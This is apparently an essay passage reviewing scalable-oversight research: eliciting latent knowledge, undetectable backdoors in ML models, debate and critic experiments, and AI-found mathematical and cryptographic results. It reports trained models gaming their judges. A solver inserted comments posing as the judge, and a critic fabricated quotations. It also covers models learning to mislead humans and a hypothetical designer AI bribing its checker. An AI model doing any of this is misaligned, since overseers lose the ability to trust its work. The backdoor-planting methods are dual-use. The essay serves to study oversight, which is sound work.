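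A third commenter doubted that the model could warn anyone. Suppose every simple fusion design could be turned into a bomb, and 99 per cent of the people who invented one would notice this and keep quiet, while the other 1 per cent would publish. A model trained to imitate published writing would then write like an inventor who hadn't noticed the danger.

The system could raise such questions itself. One commenter suggested that it should keep talking to users until it was confident that they understood the implications of what they wanted. This would have been enough for Wentworth's inventor, who needed only one warning, but it might not resolve a less obvious case. Suppose the system reports that a trained physicist would need a year to turn the generator into a bomb. The inventor then has to weigh cheap power for billions of people against a small number of physicists with bombs, and may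 have no settled view on which matters more. Wentworth also mentions this difficulty, noting that people don't fully understand what they want.

### The diamond vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a judge who knows exactly what she wants but can't tell whether she has it. An AI system guards a diamond by operating a vault full of complicated machinery. The system's predictor takes a camera's footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose videos they would rate highly.

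Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor would correctly forecast a video of a diamond sitting safely on its pedestal, and people would approve the actions.

The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, because a capable enough system might defeat them all. They also think something has already gone wrong if the owner needs more and more sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system.

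They would rather ask the system. If the predictor can forecast what a tampered camera will show, information about the tampering must be somewhere in its computation. So they add a second part, the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" in simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Two quite different reporters would do equally well on these cases. A direct translator reads the answer from the predictor's own model of the vault. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

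| What happens in the vault | True answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and tampers clumsily with the camera | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers in a way no person could detect | No | No | Yes |

They differ only in the last row, and people can't label such cases correctly. If people also mislabel any of the simpler cases, training will favour the human simulator, because it copies those mistakes.

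One part of the report discusses ways to get better training data. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label what really happened. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. With this data, a reporter that imitated the observer would fail in training. A reporter that imitated an ideal observer, who checked all 100, would pass, but it would still miss an attack that corrupted the camera's memory through physics unknown to people.

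AI assistants might help people learn the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues reply that a predictor could learn such things through training with fewer resources than human or automated scientists would need. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. They also consider ways to make training favour the direct translator even when both reporters give identical answers, but argue that these are not enough either.

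These worst-case arguments show how each method could fail, not how likely it is to fail, and Christiano and colleagues were optimistic about finding a better method. The vault case is also easier for the judge than the air conditioner case because she knows what it means for a diamond to be missing. If an honest reporter told her the diamond would be gone, she could reject the plan without understanding the attack. Her ignorance of physics matters because it prevents her from distinguishing an honest reporter from a human simulator.

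### Backdoors that need a key to find

All the examples above are invented, apart from the refrigerant gas, but there is a proof for one kind of hidden flaw. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can test the model's accuracy on applications it kept back. But the company may have planted a backdoor that lets it get any rejected application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. It could then sell this service to customers.

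They show how to do this in two ways. The simpler method works on any model and uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a component that looks for a valid signature hidden in the details of an application and reverses the decision if it finds one. Suppose one in 2^128 versions of those details contains a valid signature. If the bank tested a billion versions a second, it could need about 10^22 years to find one. The bank might still notice the extra component by inspecting the model.

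The other method goes undetected even under inspection, but the proof covers only certain simple kinds of model. The company uses the agreed training data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Even if the bank examines the finished model, the data and those random numbers, no fast test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Leike had this kind of attack in mind when he discussed code reviewers who find nothing wrong.

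Somebody with the key can easily demonstrate the flaw. For example, the bank picks a rejected application for a $20,000 loan, the key holder changes the amount to $20,013, and the model approves it. One example would prove little, because tiny changes can also reverse the decisions of many ordinary models. But if the key holder could do this with every application the bank picked, the bank would have to conclude that somebody else controlled its model. With the signature method, the bank could watch any number of demonstrations and still be unable to produce one itself.

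So this flaw is nearly impossible to find but easy to recognise once shown. An AI critic is therefore little help to a judge here, because without the key it would have to break the cryptography to find the flaw. Goldwasser and colleagues also consider certifying models through a training method that guarantees that no small change to an application can reverse a decision. They conclude that if someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, there is a model that looks identical to a safe one but in which a small change can reverse any decision.

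An attacker needs considerable control over training to plant a backdoor that cannot be recognised. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples cannot make a backdoor this secure. If those examples teach the model to recognise a secret trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and get a trigger detector. In tests on four language models, both attacker and defender could learn a trigger that depended on one secret position. When Kaneko based the trigger on a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance. A real defender may struggle to collect examples of the trigger. Even so, an AI system that only labels training data can hide less than one that chooses the random numbers used in training or edits the model directly.

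A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it, much as washing your hands removes germs you can't see. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) explains the idea with a program that adds and subtracts but gets a random 15 per cent of its sums wrong. To compute 40 + 25, the user picks a random number, say 17, and asks the program for 40 + 17, then 25 − 17, then the sum of the two results, 57 + 8. All three answers are right more than half the time, so the user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result. This still works if somebody has rigged the program to get 40 + 25 wrong, because the user almost never asks for that sum.

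This works because the user can rewrite one sum as several random ones. The paper proves similar results when the correct answers nearly follow certain kinds of mathematical function, such as linear or polynomial ones. There is no obvious way to rewrite a loan application as several random ones, let alone a city's traffic plan.

### What the judge is missing

These cases call for different remedies.

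| Case | What the judge lacks | What would expose the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion generator, before any warning | Attention to the right question | Somebody asking it |
| Backdoored loan model | An explanation of how to trigger the flaw | A demonstration by the key holder |
| Air conditioner with a harmful gas | Knowledge of the world | New science |
| Diamond vault attacked through unknown physics | Knowledge of the world | An honest reporter, or an independent check that the system can't fake |
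| Fusion generator, after a warning about physicists | A settled view of what is wanted | No further fact about the generator |

A helpful critic would be enough in the first two rows if it knew about the flaw. In the next two, the critic might have to teach the judge some physics or chemistry, and the judge would have to decide whether to believe it. In the last row, the judge could understand everything the critic says and still not know what to do.

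### Flaws that stay unconvincing

In the exchange over Wentworth's halting argument, Paul Christiano agreed that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem. But he said that it is usually quite easy to verify a correct claim that it has one, and that AI systems could find the problems. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that people would struggle to confirm even after someone had pointed it out.

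He had looked for such examples in the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers write code that should pass review but secretly misbehaves. He found the tricks relatively easy for laypeople to recognise once someone pointed them out. The winner of the 2015 contest explains in *Faking Fissile Material* that entrants wrote software to let one country verify that another was destroying real nuclear warheads. They had to hide a flaw that would let the second country destroy fakes instead. XcottCraver (2016) reports in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* that the judges received more than 40 entries.

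The contest is some evidence for Christiano's view, but it favours flaws that people can confirm, because a trick that was still unconvincing after a full explanation would be unlikely to win. The entrants were also human, and anyone who doubted an explanation could run the code.

Wentworth answered that we would usually fail to notice the examples Christiano wanted, and that if somebody presented one, we would have trouble verifying that the flaw was real and might dismiss it. He concluded that not having seen any is very weak evidence that they don't exist. He cited juries, which he called notoriously unreliable, as indirect evidence that they do. He inferred that a lawyer must sometimes point out a real problem in the other side's case that an ordinary juror can't verify.

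Juries don't show this very clearly. Another participant pointed out that courts may explain the rules badly, or jurors may ignore them. A jury that understood every argument can also reach the wrong verdict because the evidence was misleading. Wentworth's example would need cases in which a lawyer correctly identified a flaw and jurors who were trying to apply the right rules still couldn't see it.

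Christiano's answer to the problem of unnoticed examples was to look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, or that only an expert can confirm. He also suggested looking at subjects where the truth eventually comes out. For example, if Alice can't explain a vulnerability to him, she can still prove him wrong by attacking the system.

How much we can learn from a lack of examples depends on how often later events expose flaws that people failed to recognise. Suppose people examine 1,000 flaws and remain unconvinced by 100 of them, even after a correct explanation. If later events expose 30 per cent of those 100, we should expect to know of about 30. Finding none would be strong evidence that such flaws are rarer than we supposed. If later events expose only 1 per cent, we should expect to know of one, with a 37 per cent chance of knowing of none. Software is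 closer to the first case because people can run it and attack it, while plans whose harm appears decades later, or is hard to trace to its cause, are closer to the second.

The refrigerant gases fall somewhere between Christiano's easy cases and Wentworth's unrecognisable ones. Molina and Rowland pointed out the flaw in 1974, but manufacturers disputed it, and countries did not agree on a treaty to limit the gases until 1987. Scientists confirmed the danger after years of research, but a supervisor might have had to decide within a week.

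Christiano's claim is about correct reports, but a judge also hears false ones. In software, a critic can support a true report with a working attack. In atmospheric chemistry in 1974, a false warning about some other gas might have sounded as plausible as the true one. Accepting every plausible warning would lead the judge to reject many good plans, but demanding proof would let some bad ones through.

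The critic may not be honest either. *AGI Ruin* describes one AI system designing microscopic machines and another checking the design. The designer could offer to share control of the universe with the checker in return for its approval. Today's oversight methods don't usually face cooperation this sophisticated, but the example shows why a judge can't assume that a more capable critic will report what it finds.

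### When a critic finds nothing more

Another participant asked Christiano what happens after people have fixed every problem the AI critic reports. They would still need a reason to believe the critic when it says everything is fine.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 designs, of which only 10 are safe. A critic finds a flaw in 95 per cent of the unsafe designs, and people confirm the flaws and reject those designs, about 940 in all. About 60 designs remain, including the 10 safe ones. A design that passes therefore has only a one-in-six chance of being safe, even though every flaw the critic reported was real and easy to confirm. Training the system to avoid the critic's objections could make this worse, because it rewards designs with hidden flaws as well as safe ones.

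Christiano replied to a similar point about fraud by arguing that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching the culprit. If a critic catches each act of sabotage 30 per cent of the time, independently, a system that must commit 20 will escape detection less than once in 1,000 times. This makes oversight useful against a system that must cheat repeatedly, as long as people respond to the first discovery. But a system that needs only one irreversible act would succeed 70 per cent of the time.

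Developers could estimate the critic's success rate by planting flaws and counting how many it finds. But they can plant only flaws they understand, so a critic that finds every one might still miss an attack that depends on physics they don't know.

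## Experiments with human and AI judges

A developer can test a critic by planting flaws and counting how many it finds. Researchers have run similar but larger experiments on judges. They choose questions whose answers they know, withhold the answers from a judge, let a stronger AI system advise the judge, and count how often the judge is right.

Many of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. Researchers usually assign it the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human approval, where the judge hears only from the system that is rewarded for approval.

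### People judging debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people judge claims about ten scientific and technological topics that few of them were likely to know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). One question was whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Each person picked a claim, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, then picked again.

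| What the judges received | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, then a question about a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, with several judges voting and confident votes counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the changes in the first and last rows were statistically significant. The 16-point gain in the first row also makes debate look better than it should. Those judges began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so part of their gain may be a return to chance. After the debate, they still chose the false claim more than 40 per cent of the time.

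Confident judgements were right more often. In the groups that judged the same claim before and after a debate, 61.3 per cent of the later judgements were right. Among judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75 per cent were right. A supervisor could choose to act on these alone, but they made up only 27.6 per cent of the total, and a quarter of them were wrong.

Strong prior opinions make judging harder. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent in 448 debate sessions, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent in 448 sessions with a single adviser.

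In the single-adviser sessions, true corrections persuaded human judges more often than false ones did. Judges who started out wrong switched 75 per cent of the time when the adviser argued for the right answer, while judges who started out right gave up their answer 51 per cent of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one.

### Missing facts or better reasoning

In both studies, the debaters may have helped mainly by supplying facts. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters reference sources to cite. Carro and colleagues hid no documents, but their judges knew little about the topics. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it provides information the judge lacks.

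This matters because a superhuman system would also reason better than its judges. Quoting a reliable source can give a judge a missing fact, but a judge who can't follow an argument may still be unable to follow it after hearing both sides.

Earlier experiments created the information gap on purpose by letting the debaters read a long story while the judge had to answer questions about it without reading it in full. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2022, debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly help judges. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debates helped judges when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4.

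Better AI debaters changed that. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) made debaters more persuasive, for example by having a model write 16 arguments and keeping the best. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the comparison was somewhat unfair to the single advisers because the AI judge believed them about 90 per cent of the time. The speaker's team then trained a better-calibrated judge and found that debate was still the only method in which stronger advisers made the judge significantly more accurate.

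That later work, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), also examined how the debaters improved. They learned to use more evidence from the story, while explicitly refuting the other side did not seem to affect the judge's decisions. This supports the idea that debate helped by revealing evidence hidden from the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage in this line of work shrank when the judge could read the story too, which also supports this idea.

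### Judges who see the whole problem

In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a stronger model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle. In the debate condition, a critic running on the same model said whether it agreed with the answer and why. The AI judge received the problem, the proposed answer and all the arguments, then decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers weighted right and wrong answers equally when scoring judges, so a judge could not do well by approving everything.

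| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Debate's gain over a single adviser, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic had said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked less once they had a critic. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. In the rest of the verdicts it gave with a critic,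 it tended to summarise the critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

Where debate helped, it reduced the judges' approval of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. For example, a critic could name an input on which a program failed, and the judge could work through that input. The critic helped the judge with reasoning, because the judge already had all the information it needed to find the flaw.

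Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later rounds changed at most 6 per cent of verdicts. The debate theorems rely on a long exchange, so Elasky and colleagues measured something closer to the value of a second opinion.

Their result fits the earlier work on written critiques that they summarise. William Saunders and colleagues showed in 2022 that critiques written by a model help people find flaws in summaries, and Nat McAleese and colleagues found the same for computer code in 2024. The critic models also reported problems that did not exist. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models write better critiques but also produce work that is harder to criticise, so a more capable critic doesn't necessarily make a more capable system easier to oversee.

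A critic can also detect a flaw but fail to convince the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues used an answer key to train a critic of mathematical solutions in two ways. When they rewarded it for saying whether a solution was correct, it learned to do so accurately. When they rewarded it for leading a weaker AI judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy for the critic to learn from.

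Hearing both sides can make weak AI judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues showed AI judges debates about the same ten topics. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though this drop was not quite significant. The accuracy of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, slightly worse than guessing.

Adding more AI judges did not reliably help either. Carro and colleagues told some judges to hold a false belief about the topic and others a true one, then let them discuss the debate in groups of three. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges changed their answer 25.8 per cent of the time when they were right and 17.7 per cent of the time when they were wrong. In groups that mixed different models and personas, the pattern reversed, to 18.7 and 25.8 per cent. The difference between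 the two kinds of group could be chance at this size, but it was clear in groups of seven.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two AI advisers cooperate instead of debating. They used expert-level questions on which the advisers disagreed and one was right. The advisers looked for the step or premise behind their disagreement and could change their minds. Weak judges were then right 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent (about chance) after an ordinary debate.

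This method improves accuracy partly by giving the judge less to decide. Jiang and colleagues assume that the judge nearly always accepts an answer both advisers agree on, so the result depends mostly on whether the advisers agree on the correct answer. They also assume that the advisers reason honestly, but a supervisor who already knew that would have much less need to check.

### How oversight changes with the gap

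*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent, and studies how the overseer's chances of winning fall as the opponent gets stronger. It rates the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. A chess player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores.

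They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability:

| Game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding hidden culprits | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. They also come from curves fitted to the results of games between existing models, so they are reliable only if those curves continue. The games set the overseer different tasks, so the figures don't show that a city could make backdoors five times easier to catch by holding a debate about them.

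The estimates concern nested oversight, in which people use one trusted system to check a slightly stronger one, then use that one to check the next. Smaller steps make each check easier but require more checks, any of which can fail. If each of ten steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all ten succeed only about 60 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues therefore looked for the number of steps that gives the best overall chance of success.

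### Training for the judge's approval

The advisers in most of these experiments had never trained against the judge they were trying to persuade. Kenton and colleagues did train a model against its judge, rewarding it when a weaker model approved its solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the test problems itself. The stronger model began slightly below that and soon overtook it. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

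The solver's answers improved at first, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. It had learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, it was doing this in about 90 per cent of cases. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The researchers then added a critic. If six of the judge's eight votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model played both roles, which were trained together. With the critic, accuracy rose and then levelled off instead of falling.

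| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on the test problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge and the answer key. I think the lack of a later decline is more useful than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

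The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, even against correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting objections to 50 to 150 words, though this may be too short to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge by making it answer briefly and without hidden reasoning, the critic made up quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply helped this judge, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply.

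In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the same experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend some of this behaviour. They argue that developers would use only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so the critic can argue its case like a lawyer, regardless of the merits, as long as the solver's answers improve. They also suggest that a model trained hard against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will learn to exploit the judge's mistakes unless something in the training counteracts this.

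Human judges have the same weakness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that people approved more wrong answers to questions and programming tasks after models had trained on human feedback. The researchers also trained models that were rewarded for correctness and not for persuasion. Those models gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, their explanations were generally unconvincing, and people often marked themselves as unsure.

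Training for approval can make wrong answers more convincing, and right answers can still be unconvincing after training for correctness. One remedy is to train for answers that are easy to check. Elasky and colleagues describe 2024 work in which Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues repeatedly trained a model, in an adversarial game with a small checker, to write solutions that the checker could evaluate. The solutions became more legible. Elasky and colleagues point out that the method aims at clear reasoning rather than true conclusions, so a judge is still needed, though the judge's task is easier.

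### Whether models judge better than they produce

Developers often rely on a model being better at recognising a good answer than at writing one, for example when they generate many answers and use a model to pick the best. Davidson and colleagues distinguish two reasons why this might work. A model may recognise a fact it could not recall, as people can with a name on a list. Checking an answer may also take less computation than finding it, as when testing a setting in the switch puzzle. They also cite evidence that models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it.

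In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the stronger models solved 60 to 74 per cent of problems and judged 76 to 91 per cent of answers correctly. These figures make judging look easier than it is, because a judge only has to choose between yes and no, while a program can go wrong in many ways. If a model solves 74 per cent of problems, a judge that approves all of its answers without reading them will be right 74 per cent of the time. The gap between solving and judging also did not predict where debate would help, since the two pairs that gained nothing from debate had it too.

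A fixed checker also becomes less useful as the system it checks improves. *Variation in Verification* (2025) used GPT-4o to check answers from models of different strengths. Checking helped weak and medium models most, and with it some weak models performed nearly as well as much stronger ones. Strong models may benefit less because they make fewer mistakes, or because the mistakes they do make are harder to notice. The second explanation is the one that matters for supervising systems more capable than the judge.

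Setting an objective can be harder than judging an answer, because writing a standard requires coming up with answers rather than being shown them. According to *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a model that can judge an answer it is given may still leave out acceptable answers when asked to list them all. Similarly, an engineer might recognise a good traffic plan on sight but write a score that penalises it, because nobody had thought of that kind of plan.

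### One bad option in a million

All of these accuracy figures are averages over a particular set of answers. A system that searches for approval doesn't return an average answer.

Suppose one option in a million is bad but passes the judge, and the judge is right about all the others. On options picked at random, this judge is 99.9999 per cent accurate. If a system draws n options independently, the chance that it meets at least one of the bad ones that pass is

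1 − (1 − 10^−6)^n.

| Options drawn | Chance of meeting a bad one that passes |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

Whether the system then submits the bad option depends on how it chooses. Suppose one option in 1,000 is good and passes. A system that submits the first option to pass will submit a bad one only about once in 1,000 times, however long it has to search. But suppose it submits the option with the highest score, and the bad options that pass score slightly higher than any good one because they happen to match the judge's mistakes. After 10 million draws, it will almost always submit a bad one, even though the judge's average accuracy is the same.

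Random tests would be very unlikely to reveal an error that occurs once in a million cases. Ruling out that error rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about three million tests, and Carro and colleagues collected 507 human decisions. The errors they found were far more common. If one option in 20 is bad but passes, a system that draws 20 options has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one of these.

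Arcadia Alignment, a research group, measured the effect of a search of about this size. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers to each question, and a weaker model, acting as judge, scored each one. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the system submitted the best-scoring answer out of as many as 20. On ten programming questions, as the system chose from more answers, the judge's approval of the submitted answers rose, but fewer of them were correct. On visual puzzles, the same kind of search raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, because high scores still went mostly to correct answers.

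Adding a critic stopped the decline on the programming questions. Letting the critic pick its most damaging objection made no measurable difference, though the main experiments covered only 28 questions. In early training trials by Kenton and colleagues, however, a critic that did not train along with the solver helped no more than having no critic. The two results may be compatible, because choosing among 20 answers puts much less pressure on a judge than a full training run does.

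A fixed critic might stop being enough as the system searches more options. Suppose a critic exposes 95 per cent of the bad options that would otherwise fool the judge, leaving one option in 20 million that still does. A search of 10 million options then has a 39 per cent chance of finding one, and a search of 100 million has a more than 99 per cent chance. The critic has made exploits 20 times rarer, so a system that searches 20 times as many options is as likely to find one as it was without the critic. A critic that keeps learning can do better if it learns to catch new exploits as quickly as the system finds them.

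Rare errors are more dangerous in training than in independent draws, because rewarding an exploit once makes the system more likely to use it again. A trick that first appears in one answer in a million can end up in almost every answer, much as posing as the judge did in the mathematics experiment.

### Systems far beyond their judges

All of these experiments need an answer key, which limits them to questions that somebody can already settle. Even for those questions, a reliable key can be hard to get. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a follow-up post by Elasky and colleagues, reports that machine-generated labels for which answers were correct were often wrong. The researchers abandoned three sets of programming and mathematics problems for this reason. Carro and colleagues wrote their own true and false claims and did not have experts check them.

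Researchers can partly imitate the problem of judging a superhuman adviser by choosing judges who know less than the researchers do. For example, they could show an air conditioner design to people who know no physics, have AI systems debate whether it would work, and compare the judges' verdicts with the truth. That would test whether a judge can learn the missing physics from a debate. The same test wouldn't work for physics that nobody knows, because researchers would have no correct answers to compare the verdicts with.

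The advisers in these experiments also did what the researchers set them to do. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that systems that were already somewhat misaligned could easily cooperate to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues did instruct solvers to give wrong answers, and the solvers soon learned in training to ignore the instruction. But those solvers usually lost reward for wrong answers, so training discouraged them. A system that cheated only when the judge would not notice would lose no reward, so training would not discourage the cheating.

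The gaps in ability were also modest. In the mathematics experiment, the judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the test problems, and the best-trained solver could solve 77.3 per cent. Kenton and colleagues argue that modest gaps may be realistic if developers use each generation of AI to judge the next, so that no judge evaluates a system far more capable than itself. People would then depend on a long chain of judges, and an error early in the chain could affect every later judge.

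Researchers can widen the gap step by step and watch how the results change. But even if the trend is steady, performance could still fail suddenly beyond the range they tested, as it did in the simulations by Pan and colleagues.

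## The record of checking in mathematics, cryptography, software and everyday purchases

Outside of experiments, mathematicians, cryptographers, programmers and shoppers have to judge work without an answer key, and later events have sometimes shown whether they were right. Their checks have taken from a few hours to eleven years.

### A function that anyone can test

A polynomial function adds and multiplies its input numbers to produce new ones. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the function stretches space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the function never folds or crushes the space near any point. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller put into its current form in 1939, is the claim that every such function has an inverse, meaning another function that undoes it.

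On 19 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had found. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reproduces the function, which turns three numbers x, y and z into three others:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

If two inputs give the same output, the function can't be undone, because you can't tell from the output which input produced it. Here (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who can work with fractions can confirm this. For the second input, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and the first formula gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. Showing that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes more algebra, but a computer can do it at once.

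Claude had found a counterexample to a conjecture that had been open for 87 years. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning, other people had verified the counterexample and checked it in Lean. They had to recognise a flaw that had already been shown to them. They didn't need to know how Claude had found the function or whether it was trying to fool them, because they could check the sums of the fractions regardless.

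The check confirmed that the function is a counterexample, but the two-dimensional version of the conjecture is still open. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, regretted that the function came without an explanation of why the conjecture fails.

### An attack that runs in four hours

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message. An international team that included researchers at Leiden University designed it to withstand quantum computers and entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. On 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST chose HAWK as one of nine candidates for the third round (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round*, 2026).

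By then Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was close to breaking the scheme or soon would be. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model found an attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, after experts had reviewed it for two years. The researcher who supervised the work was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but they didn't know whether this could be done. Of two copies of the model that worked on the question, one dismissed the idea as infeasible and the other made it work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a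 secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

Checking the attack took much less work than finding it. A sceptic can create a key, run the code and see whether it recovers the key. The expected running time is about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server (The Hacker News, 2026). Anthropic published the attack on 28 July. A cryptographer independently confirmed it within about five hours, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the announcement. Qtonic Quantum (2026) warns against treating those 17 hours as the time the designers needed to evaluate the attack, because Anthropic had shown it to them in June.

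The larger versions of HAWK, which were meant for real use, are still impractical to attack. But the designers would have had to double the key size to restore the intended security, and HAWK's main advantage was its efficiency.

Two years of review had therefore not shown that HAWK was free of serious flaws. The reviewers had looked for one and failed to find it, much as computer scientists had failed to find the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. As far as anyone knows, nobody had hidden this flaw on purpose. The designer of an undetectable backdoor would have made the search even harder. Confirming the attack also does not show whether the other eight candidates are secure.

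### Proofs that a computer checks

Confirming a theorem about infinitely many cases requires checking every step of its proof, because no test can run through all the cases. Lean lets a computer do this checking.

In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which implies that waves can focus extremely sharply, but only briefly. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. An OpenAI model proved the conjecture in every dimension on 18 October 2026, and OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof the next day, according to 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*.

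Translating proofs into Lean used to be too slow for most research. *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* (Thakker, 2026) compares an older estimate of 40 hours per textbook page with the 17 hours that OpenAI needed to check its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. At the older rate, a 100-page proof would have taken 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

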